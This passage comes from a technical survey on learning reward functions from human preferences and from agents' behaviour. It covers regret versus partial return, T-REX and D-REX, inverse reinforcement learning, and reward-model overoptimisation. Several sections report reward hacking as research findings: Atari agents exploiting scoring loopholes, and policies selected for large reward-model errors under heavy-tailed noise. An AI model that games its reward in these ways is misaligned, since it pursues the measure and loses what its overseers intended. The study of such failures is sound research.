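The van's first state has a value of −5. Moving towards the destination gives a return of −2 and ends in a state worth −3, so the regret is −5 − (−5) = 0. Moving away also gives a return of −2 but ends in a state worth −7, so the regret is −5 − (−9) = 4. Using regret instead of return, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 98 percent preference for the segment that moves towards the destination.

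Partial return and regret can also favour opposite segments. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet, but the second has less regret. For complete trajectories from the same start state, partial return and regret give the same ranking if transitions are deterministic, because no future rewards remain.

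When results depend on chance, the formula above can give a good score to a bad decision that turns out well. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 100. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, but a winning ticket earns 99. Knox and colleagues therefore define the regret of a step as the value of the state minus the expected return from taking the chosen action and behaving optimally afterwards. Buying a ticket then has a regret of 0.9 whether it wins or loses. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats judgment by the actual outcome as a separate account, called change in expected return.

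### What each kind of judgment can identify

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof assumes that rankers compare all pairs of segments of some fixed length, prefer the one with less regret more than half the time, and split evenly when regrets are equal. Regret is never negative and is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal, so the top-ranked segments contain all the optimal actions and no others. Any reward function that reproduces the preferences must put the same segments at the top, so it has the same optimal policies. The proof doesn't depend on a particular link function, and it holds even if rankers make no errors. However, the two reward functions may rank imperfect policies differently.

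Comparisons based on partial return can fail to identify the optimal policies even when the result of every action is certain. Suppose an agent can end its task immediately for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour to the end. The detour is better if each step gives a reward of −4, but worse if each gives −6. An error-free ranker who compares single-step rewards prefers a detour step to the immediate exit in both cases. A ranker who judges by regret prefers the first step of the detour when the steps give −4 and the immediate exit when they give −6.

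Comparisons of equal-length segments by partial return also can't reveal a constant added to every reward, even though that constant can change the best policy when a task can end early. Under regret, a constant that changes the best policy also changes which segments have zero regret, so the comparisons reveal it. Finally, single-step comparisons by partial return can't show how much a ranker cares about the future, because the partial return of one step doesn't depend on the discount factor. Regret does depend on it, through the values of the states.

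### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to drive a van around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins added 1 dollar and roadblocks subtracted 1. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments.

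Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences on 1,245 different pairs. The table shows how well each account predicted answers held out from fitting. The last column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the account assigned to a participant's actual answer.

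| Account | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret fits people's answers better than partial return does, although neither account predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two accounts predict different answers, so the difference in fit would probably be smaller for randomly chosen pairs.

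They then used each account to learn a reward function and trained a policy on it. With about 180 preferences or more, both accounts always produced near-optimal policies, and regret almost always gave the higher return. With about 18 to 90 preferences, regret produced near-optimal policies more often. Partial return did this well only after the researchers collected another 375 preferences on pairs chosen to improve its performance. With only the first 1,437, it always did worse than choosing actions at random. Regret also did better on 100 artificial delivery tasks in which each account learned from preferences it had generated itself.

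Regret has a computational disadvantage because each change to the candidate reward function can change the best policy, and with it the value of every state. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again each time by calculating in advance what a fixed set of policies would do, then using the best of them under each candidate reward. A suitable set may be hard to find for complex tasks. The regret model also assumes that rankers can recognise good behaviour, which is less likely when they lack expertise.

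### Fitting regret as if it were return

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on partial return often work even if people judge by regret. Fitting the partial-return formula to regret-based preferences gives each step its optimal advantage, which is minus its regret. For the van, a move towards the destination gets 0 and a move away gets −2. These numbers are the original rewards after potential shaping by the values of the states, so an agent trained on them has the same optimal policies. It may also learn faster, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best.

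However, the partial-return formula leaves a constant undetermined. If the fit adds 1.5 to each of these numbers, one move away from the destination and one move back earn −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so without discounting the van can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth. A negative constant can make an agent end a task it should continue.

Knox and colleagues compared training on the learned numbers with choosing the action that has the highest number in each state. Adding a constant to all the numbers does not affect that choice. In 1,080 runs on small grids, the two methods performed differently 75 times. The researchers correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75 runs, based on whether any loop had a positive total and whether the optimal policy ends the task. Including segments that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each extra step, moved the constant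 closer to its correct value, but not all the way.

This analysis also suggests another interpretation of language-model training. Developers typically train a chatbot to maximise the reward of its next response, as if the conversation then ended. This is hard to justify if the reward measures only the response's immediate benefit. But if annotators judge by regret, the learned score reflects the response's expected effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct.

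Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a similar mistake can be much more harmful. Their example has three states, which can be pictured as a waiting room, a corridor and a prize. Suppose the waiting room has a reward of 0, and an attempt to leave it for the corridor succeeds one time in 100. The corridor has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the prize, which has a reward of 100 and leads back to the waiting room. Always moving on earns an average of about 0.97 per step, while staying in the corridor forever earns −1, the worst possible result.

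Suppose rankers compare pairs of single moves from the same state and consider the value of the state each move leads to. Because the starting state is the same, their choices depend only on these values. If the learned reward depends only on the state, a partial-return fit gives each state its value as a reward. The corridor's reward is then 97 higher than the waiting room's, and the prize's is 99 higher. Since the prize is rarely available, an agent trained on these rewards stays in the corridor. Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the prize is large and rare enough.

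Judging by change in expected return would produce the same choices in this example, because the value of a shared starting state cancels. Regret would lead to different choices, because it ignores whether an attempt to leave the waiting room succeeds. The 2023 analysis is more reassuring because its model learns a number for each step, so it can also subtract the value of the state the agent leaves. Staying in the corridor then gets about −2. The model can learn this subtraction from comparisons between moves from different states, but only if rankers take each segment's starting state into account.

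### Separating goals from beliefs

Rankers may also be wrong about what will happen after a segment ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One segment takes the robot one step to the left edge, and the other takes it two steps towards the treasure on the right. A ranker who mistakenly believes that the robot can leave through the left edge and reappear on the right may prefer the first segment. If the learning algorithm uses the true layout and treats the ranker as knowing it too, it will infer that the ranker wants the robot to go left.

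Their alternative is to score a segment by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + the ranker's own estimate of the last state's value

The algorithm learns the reward function and the ranker's estimates as two separate functions. When two segments end in the same state, the estimates cancel and the ranker's choice depends only on the rewards. Given the rewards, choices between segments that end in different states reveal the estimates. The ranker's mistake about the edge then appears as a high estimate for the leftmost cell, not as a reward for going there.

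Marklund and Van Roy proved that this separation works under two assumptions. First, some reward function can represent the ranker's preferences between long-run futures. Second, the ranker judges each segment by imagining how it would continue, using a consistent picture of the agent's policy and environment. This picture can be wrong, but the agent's starting point in it must not affect how often the agent visits each state in the long run.

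A simulation on a 5 by 5 grid generated choices for two artificial rankers who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for a grid of only 25 cells. Exaggerating the rankers' estimates slowed learning, while using only segments with the same ending sped it up.

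The table shows whether unlimited comparisons generally recover a reward function that matches the ranker's goals. Each row is a way the ranker might judge trajectories, and each column is a way the learning algorithm might assume the ranker judges them.

| Ranker judges by | Fit assumes partial return | Fit assumes regret | Fit assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
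| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table, but this doesn't show people judge this way. In the delivery experiment, Knox and colleagues tested a version that used the true values of the last states, and assuming regret worked at least as well for learning rewards. But participants had just learned the rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about rankers with mistaken beliefs.

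### What limited attention hides

All these accounts assume that rankers notice the differences that matter to them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* drops this assumption and models the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = default + attention × reward gap

The reward gap is the difference the ranker would see after careful thought. Attention is zero or positive and can vary from pair to pair. The default covers habits unrelated to reward, such as favouring the option on the left.

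Choice probabilities alone cannot separate rewards, attention, and defaults. For any rewards and any levels of attention, the model fits the data perfectly if the default for each pair equals the observed log-odds minus attention times the reward gap. For example, a 73 percent preference for A over B has log-odds of about 1. With no default, the reward gap could be 1 with attention of 1, or 10 with attention of 0.1. The gap could also be −1 with attention of 1 and a default of 2, in which case B is better.

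If there are no defaults, the majority in each pair is right, but the sizes of the reward gaps are still unknown. A Bradley-Terry fit can even get the order wrong. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the difference between B and C is especially easy to see. Rankers prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent, and B to C 88 percent. B then wins 64 percent of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60 percent, so the fit ranks B first.

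Asking more people doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Even if attention is known and there is no default, the number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of attention. According to the paper's lower bound, telling a gap of 1 from a gap of −1 with at most a 5 percent chance of error takes at least 4 judgments when attention is 1 and at least about 325 when it is 0.1.

In an experiment that the paper reanalyses, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The paper therefore recommends recording response times or other signs of effort, and testing interventions that raise attention. If people are evenly split between two responses, a developer could highlight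 the factual claims in both and ask again. If the split then moves away from 50 percent, the original task may have hidden a real difference, although the highlighting could also introduce a new default. Where such data are unavailable, assuming explicit limits on how much attention can vary would still give a range of possible rewards.

### Matching the ranker to the model

Developers can also influence how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery task by displaying each segment's partial return or regret, teaching people to calculate it, or changing only the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgment by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgment by regret. The table compares each intervention with a control group.

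| Intervention | Target | Answers closer to target? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Display the quantity | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Teach it in the same task | Partial return | Yes | Worse |
| Teach it in the same task | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Teach it in a different task | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Teach it in a different task | Regret | No clear change | Better |
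| Change the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Change the question | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

Displaying the quantity requires the true reward function, so it is impractical outside experiments. The other interventions had only nine or ten people per group, so small effects are uncertain. Teaching regret in one task and testing it in another may have tired people, since they reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because people without special training already tended to judge by regret.

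Wording can have unintended effects as well. In a version of the task with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge paths by the change in expected return. The clearest shift was instead towards judging by regret. Developers should test a question before relying on it.

If rankers understand the task well, asking them about the quality of decisions and fitting a regret model seems a reasonable starting point for most tasks. If they may misjudge what happens next, it is safer to show them the rest of the trajectory or to compare segments that end in the same state. Complete trajectories from the same start also remove most of the disagreement between the accounts, but they take longer to watch and give less information about individual steps. One-step segments are quick to judge, but those judgments depend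 most on the ranker's expectations about the future.

When chance affects the result, instructions should tell rankers whether to judge the decision or its result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both judgments. Judging results shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judging decisions shows that buying a ticket is a mistake.

A developer can check which account fits by including pairs on which they disagree. The table shows the predictions for three such pairs.

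| Pair of segments | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same place, one van approaches the destination and the other moves away | Indifferent | Prefers approaching | Prefers approaching |
| Two vans end in the same place, one by approaching the destination and the other by moving away | Indifferent | Prefers approaching | Indifferent |
| Two people buy the same lottery ticket and only one wins | Prefers winning | Indifferent | Prefers winning |

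These predictions assume that rankers know the rewards and how the task works, so the test is easiest in a practice task with rules that the developer can teach. A few judgments can be enough. With the regrets of 0 and 4 calculated earlier, at least nine of ten independent judgments of the first pair would almost always favor approaching if people judged by regret, but this would happen only about 1 percent of the time if they judged by partial return.

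## Rankings read off from agents' behaviour

Researchers can rank trajectories without a judge, either by how far into training the agent was when it produced them or by how much random noise they added to its actions. They can also treat each action an agent takes as preferred to the actions it passed up. These methods belong to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent pursuing it. The methods mostly use the formulas of Bradley, Terry and Luce, but the noise in these formulas no longer represents variation in a judge's impressions, so the scores have a different meaning.

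### Ordering demonstrations by quality or age

Most earlier methods looked for a reward function that made the demonstrations nearly optimal, so an agent trained on it rarely did better than the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX instead looks for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

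T-REX starts with a set of demonstrations ordered from worst to best. For most of the Atari games tested, the researchers recorded 12 complete playthroughs by an agent at successive points in its training and ranked them by true score. They then drew pairs of playthroughs, cut a segment of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labelled the segment from the higher-ranked playthrough as the winner. They fitted a reward network to these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and trained a new agent on the learned reward.

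The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. The table shows these results next to those of D-REX, a follow-up method that used different demonstrations. Each trained agent's score is the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

| Game | Best demonstration, T-REX | Agent trained with T-REX | Best demonstration, D-REX | Agent trained with D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
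| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

An agent can score highly even when the learned reward is inaccurate. In Q*bert, the T-REX reward matched the true score poorly, but the agent found it could score points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

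Brown and colleagues also tried ranking demonstrations of simulated robots by age, on the assumption that an agent improves as it trains. The results were mostly comparable to those with true rankings. In one robot task, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 percent of pairs. If an agent stops improving halfway through training, about a quarter of all pairs contain two demonstrations from the second half. Ranking by age orders these pairs no better than chance, so about 12 percent of all pairs are in the wrong order.

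Age decides which item wins each comparison, replacing Thurstone's assumption that the item with the higher momentary impression wins. A ranking by age or quality contains each pair once and never contradicts itself, so it has no dispersion to serve as a unit for the scale. If each demonstration had its own score, the scores would grow without limit during fitting, as they do with any consistent set of labels.

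Cutting the demonstrations into segments brings back some inconsistency, because a good stretch of a poor game can lose to a bad stretch of a good game. This can keep the scores finite, but their unit then depends on the mix of demonstrations. Suppose every segment is either good or bad. If 60 percent of the better game's segments are good, and 40 percent of the worse game's, a good segment wins 69 percent of its comparisons with bad ones, and the fitted gap is 0.81. If the shares are 90 and 10 percent, it wins 98.8 percent of them and the gap is 4.39, even though the true difference in reward between a good segment and a bad one is the same.

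### Ordering demonstrations by injected noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for ranked demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator. It then runs this policy at several noise levels, where the noise level is the fraction of the time that a random action replaces the policy's choice. D-REX ranks trajectories with less noise above those with more, treats those with the same noise level as equally good, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

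Ranking trajectories by noise level works if the demonstrator is better than random and performance falls as noise rises. In that case, features that become more common with noise are probably bad, and features that are equally common at every level probably don't matter. The ranking also rules out some reward functions that demonstrations alone can't. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, but it gives every trajectory the same return, which contradicts the ranking.

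Agents trained with D-REX on seven Atari games and two simulated robot tasks beat the best demonstration in all of them except Pong. In Q*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

Noise level is a better guide to which trajectory has the higher return than to how much higher it is. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) proved in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that, for three trajectories with different noise levels, the D-REX loss places the return of the one with the middle noise level halfway between the other two returns. Noise levels of 0, 1 and 100 percent therefore give the same spacing as levels of 0, 50 and 100 percent. The proof assumes the three returns can take any value, whereas a real reward network also has to fit features that the trajectories share.

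Chen and colleagues then measured how performance falls with noise in five Atari games and five robot tasks. An S-shaped curve accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation on average, compared with 81.2 percent under the assumption they attribute to D-REX. Their method first uses an earlier technique to infer an initial reward function and policy from the demonstrations. It then adds noise to the policy, uses the initial reward function to estimate the return at each noise level, fits an S-shaped curve to the estimates, and trains a new reward function to match the curve. In three robot tasks, the correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.85, 0.80 and 0.62 for D-REX. The sizes of the rewards learned this way depend on the initial reward function, which depends on assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves.

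Later work questioned this use of noise. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that how much noise harms performance depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and that random actions may produce only a limited range of bad behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that performance in more complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases.

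### An agent's actions as noisy comparisons

An agent's ordinary choices can also serve as comparisons. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s, meaning the expected return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a with probability

P(a in state s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β, the inverse temperature, measures how consistently the agent picks the better action. An agent with a β of zero chooses at random.

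This is Luce's choice model with βQ as the score. With two actions, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

When a ranking is read off from an agent's behaviour, the noise comes from the agent's imperfect optimisation instead of a judge's varying impressions. Unlike a ranking by age, behaviour provides repeated comparisons whenever the agent returns to a state, so the agent's inconsistency can serve as a unit for measuring the gaps between options. As with human rankers, an observer who doesn't know how noisy the choices are (here, the value of β) can't determine the absolute size of those gaps.

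A second common model, maximum causal entropy, describes an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for varying its actions. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies what this agent's behaviour reveals about its rewards. When each action has only one possible result and every trajectory starts in the same state, the agent produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to e^(return). The odds between two trajectories then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and unlimited observations determine all the returns up to a shared constant. The observations also determine the rewards of individual steps, up to a constant, if the possible trajectories combine the steps in enough different ways.

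Reading rankings off an agent's behaviour fails when the agent has little control. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a completely random next state. Even if one state has a reward 10 units higher than the others, the agent chooses its actions at random, because none of them makes that state more likely. It would behave the same way if all the rewards were equal. A human ranker could reveal the difference by preferring trajectories that passed through the better state.

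### Why better agents reveal less

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what an observer with unlimited data can learn about the reward function from each kind of policy. A Boltzmann-rational policy with known β determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, as does a policy that maximises causal entropy with a known weight on the entropy bonus. The observer could therefore tell which of any two policies is better in the same environment, including policies the agent would rarely follow. Observing trajectories instead of the policy adds uncertainty only about steps the agent can never reach.

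An optimal policy reveals much less. Even if it takes each optimal action some of the time, it shows only which actions are best in each state. Suppose a robot can choose among three routes with returns of 10, 9 and 0. It always takes the first, and would still do so if the other two returns were swapped or were both −1,000. An observer learns that the first route is best, but not whether either of the others would be a tolerable substitute.

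Watching the optimal agent's trajectories reveals less still, because the agent never enters some states. The rewards in those states can take almost any values, as long as they don't make it worthwhile for the agent to leave its usual path. Skalse and colleagues found these trajectories more ambiguous than almost every other data source they compared.

Beyond a certain point, the better an agent is at pursuing its reward, the less its behaviour shows about the size of reward differences. The table illustrates this for a choice between two actions whose values differ by 1. The last column uses the large-sample formula for estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.1 when β is known.

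| Inverse temperature β | Probability of the better action | Mistakes per 1,000 choices | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 269 | about 510 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 7 | about 600 |
| 50 | effectively 1 | 0 | about 2 × 10²⁰ |

A very poor agent is uninformative too, because its behaviour is nearly random. At a β of 0.1, the observer needs about 40,000 choices. The most informative β for this gap is about 2.4, at which the agent gets one choice in 12 wrong. For a gap of 0.1, the best β would be ten times as high, so a strong agent can still reveal the size of small differences.

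One remedy is to change the agent's options. If the observer blocks the robot's best route, the robot's next choice shows which of the other two it prefers. Offering it gambles would reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between the routes, as it does with human rankers. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest combining data from several environments.

### Agents that are still learning

A learning agent makes mistakes that an expert would not, and these may help an observer infer its reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer who sees an agent's successive policies during training and looks for the reward function that explains each change. This uses more information than ranking demonstrations by age, but requires an assumption about how the agent updates its policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning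 Agents* (2024) estimates the successive policies by imitation and represents the reward with a neural network, so nobody has to choose its features by hand. The method worked on simple motion-planning problems.

An agent that is learning may not make informative mistakes, however. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, first considered "no-regret" learners, whose average loss compared with the best behaviour shrinks to zero over time. Such a learner might choose the best action from the start and never try another. Its behaviour would be the same if all the actions were equally good, so no method can recover the size of the rewards from it.

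The best action is easier to find. In the simplest case, with a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer can guess that the learner's latest action is best. An agent that acted on these guesses would lose at most 1 more unit of reward in total than the learner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtained a more positive result for learners that remain Boltzmann-rational while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. With a single state, the observer counts how often the learner takes each action and calculates

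estimated reward = (log frequency − average log frequency) / β

The average error shrinks with time, even though the early counts reflect the learner's mistaken beliefs. But the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action. For the gap of 1 in the table, that probability is 0.27 when β is 1 and 0.007 when β is 5. When β is 50, the observer would probably never see the worse action, in which case the formula could not estimate its reward.

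### When the assumed behaviour is slightly wrong

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022) asked in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how far the agent can depart from the assumed model before the learned reward becomes wrong.

An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour cannot be wrong about the agent at all, whereas the Boltzmann model allows for some error. If the agent takes every action with some probability, an observer using the Boltzmann model infers a reward function with the right optimal policies exactly when the agent takes the best actions most often. The inferred reward function orders all policies correctly only if the agent is truly Boltzmann-rational, in which case the observer can be wrong only about β.

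Suppose an agent, like a ranker who sometimes presses the wrong button, chooses the worse of two actions 10 percent of the time, whatever the stakes. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the better action in each pair, but infers the same difference in value for every pair, and so concludes that a trivial mistake is as bad as a fatal one.

Confusing the two noisy models can reverse the inferred preference. For example, suppose one door leads to a single corridor with a return of 1, and another leads to two corridors with returns of 0.5 each. An agent that maximises causal entropy with a bonus weight of 1 values the second door at 0.5 + log 2 = 1.19 because it offers more variety, and chooses it 55 percent of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that the second door leads to a higher return.

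The observer can also be wrong about how much the agent discounts the future. In the earlier two-path example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the paths at 9 and 4. An observer who knows the immediate reward is 4 but assumes a discount factor of 0.5 would infer from the same gap that the later reward is 18 instead of 10.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that even an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor or the environment's dynamics can lead to an error of about 0.5 in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate measured this error with a STARC distance, scaled so that opposite reward functions are 1 apart. In 2022, they had presumed that such small mistakes would do little harm.

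Small deviations in behaviour can be even more damaging. Skalse and Abate proved that under any continuous behaviour model, including both noisy models, two almost identical policies can correspond to almost opposite reward functions. Skalse reports that the optimality model isn't robust to small deviations either.

A small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking of two actions, whether the agent is very consistent or nearly indifferent. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with a β of 1 values the best of three actions 10 units above the second and 20 above the third. It takes the second action about once in 22,000 choices and the third about once in 500 million. Swapping the values of the second and third actions would change no probability by more than 1 in 20,000, but it would change what the agent should do if the best action became unavailable. For a nearly indifferent agent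 choosing between two actions, a shift from 50.1 to 49.9 percent in how often it takes one of them is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. The results about discounting and dynamics depend on allowing a very wide range of reward functions, so reliable prior knowledge of the reward could rule out some of the bad cases. Learning the behaviour model from the same data does not solve the problem in general. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both the reward and the behaviour model from one dataset. For instance, an agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward.

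Skalse and Abate suggest combining observed behaviour with other sources of data. Human comparisons would be most useful for the options that a competent agent avoids, since its choices provide the least information about those.

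## When trajectories are optimised against the learned reward

Hevner's handwriting specimens were fixed, but a policy in training changes to raise its learned reward. Part of that reward is error, so training favours trajectories with large positive errors. It also produces kinds of trajectory that no ranker has compared.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose the learned score of a trajectory is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer generates 1,000 trajectories and keeps the one with the highest score.

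The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. On average, the largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring trajectory scores about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so each accounts for about 2.3 of this score. The errors average zero over all 1,000 trajectories, but not among trajectories selected for their scores.

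*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when errors are normal, the share of a winner's score that comes from quality equals quality's share of the variance in scores. The table applies this rule to the best of 1,000 trajectories, with the variance of quality fixed at 1.

| Error variance | Winner's score | Quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
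| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

When the reward model is noisier, the trajectory it selects has a higher score but lower quality on average. Selection still improves quality in every row, and if the errors are normal, choosing from more trajectories always improves it further. With an error variance of 1, the highest-scoring of a million trajectories has an average quality of 3.4.

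### Heavy-tailed errors

This reassuring result depends on the shape of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of quality, trajectories selected for ever higher scores end up with only average quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

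The table compares normal errors with errors from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Quality is normally distributed, and both it and the errors have a variance of 1.

| Trajectories to choose from | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
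| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

If the errors have heavy tails, the highest score among a million trajectories is about 80, and nearly all of it is error. A very high score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality, so it provides almost no information about quality.

The usual penalty on Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, measured here in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), does not solve this problem. With the t distribution, an error above 1,000 has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. A policy that raises this probability to 1 in 100, and otherwise behaves like the original model, gains an average reward of about 15 with a divergence of 0.17 nats. Raising the probability of an error above one million to 1 in 100,000 gives the same average gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With normal errors, a gain of 15 from error alone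 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that under any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence.

The errors of actual reward models seem to have lighter tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-reward text they found 1 percent of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the distribution of rewards is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

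A developer could limit the damage by capping the reward, but a cap can also hide real differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if they earned the same reward as moderate ones.

### Behaviour that is harder to score

Selecting the highest-scoring trajectory can work poorly even with well-behaved errors if some kinds of trajectory have larger errors than others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 trajectories are of a familiar kind, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 are of a new kind, with an error standard deviation of 2. Both kinds have the same distribution of quality. The highest-scoring trajectory is almost always of the new kind, and its quality averages about 1.1. The developer therefore discards the highest-scoring familiar trajectory, whose quality averages 2.9.

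Case V assumes equal dispersions, and training can push the policy towards behaviour that violates this assumption. The developer can check by asking several rankers to judge familiar and new pairs with the same predicted score gap. If their preferences match the prediction for familiar pairs but not for new ones, the scores of new trajectories are less reliable.

Errors that average zero at every level of quality are not enough either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a variance of 1. The error is zero for trajectories whose quality is below −1 or above 1, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. About one trajectory in 800 is mediocre but scores above 6 because of a large error, while only about one in a billion scores above 6 because it is excellent, so selecting for very high scores yields mediocre trajectories.

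### Robots that learned the wrong reason

A trained policy can also produce trajectories outside the range that rankers compared, and its scores then depend on how the reward model extrapolates. Tien, He and colleagues tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) with three simulated robots, one that had to reach a target, one that had to feed a patient with a spoon, and one that had to scratch a patient's itch.

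The researchers produced trajectories of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy and ranked them by the true reward. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to 52,326 comparisons per task and tested it on 1,770 comparisons from separate trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
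|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
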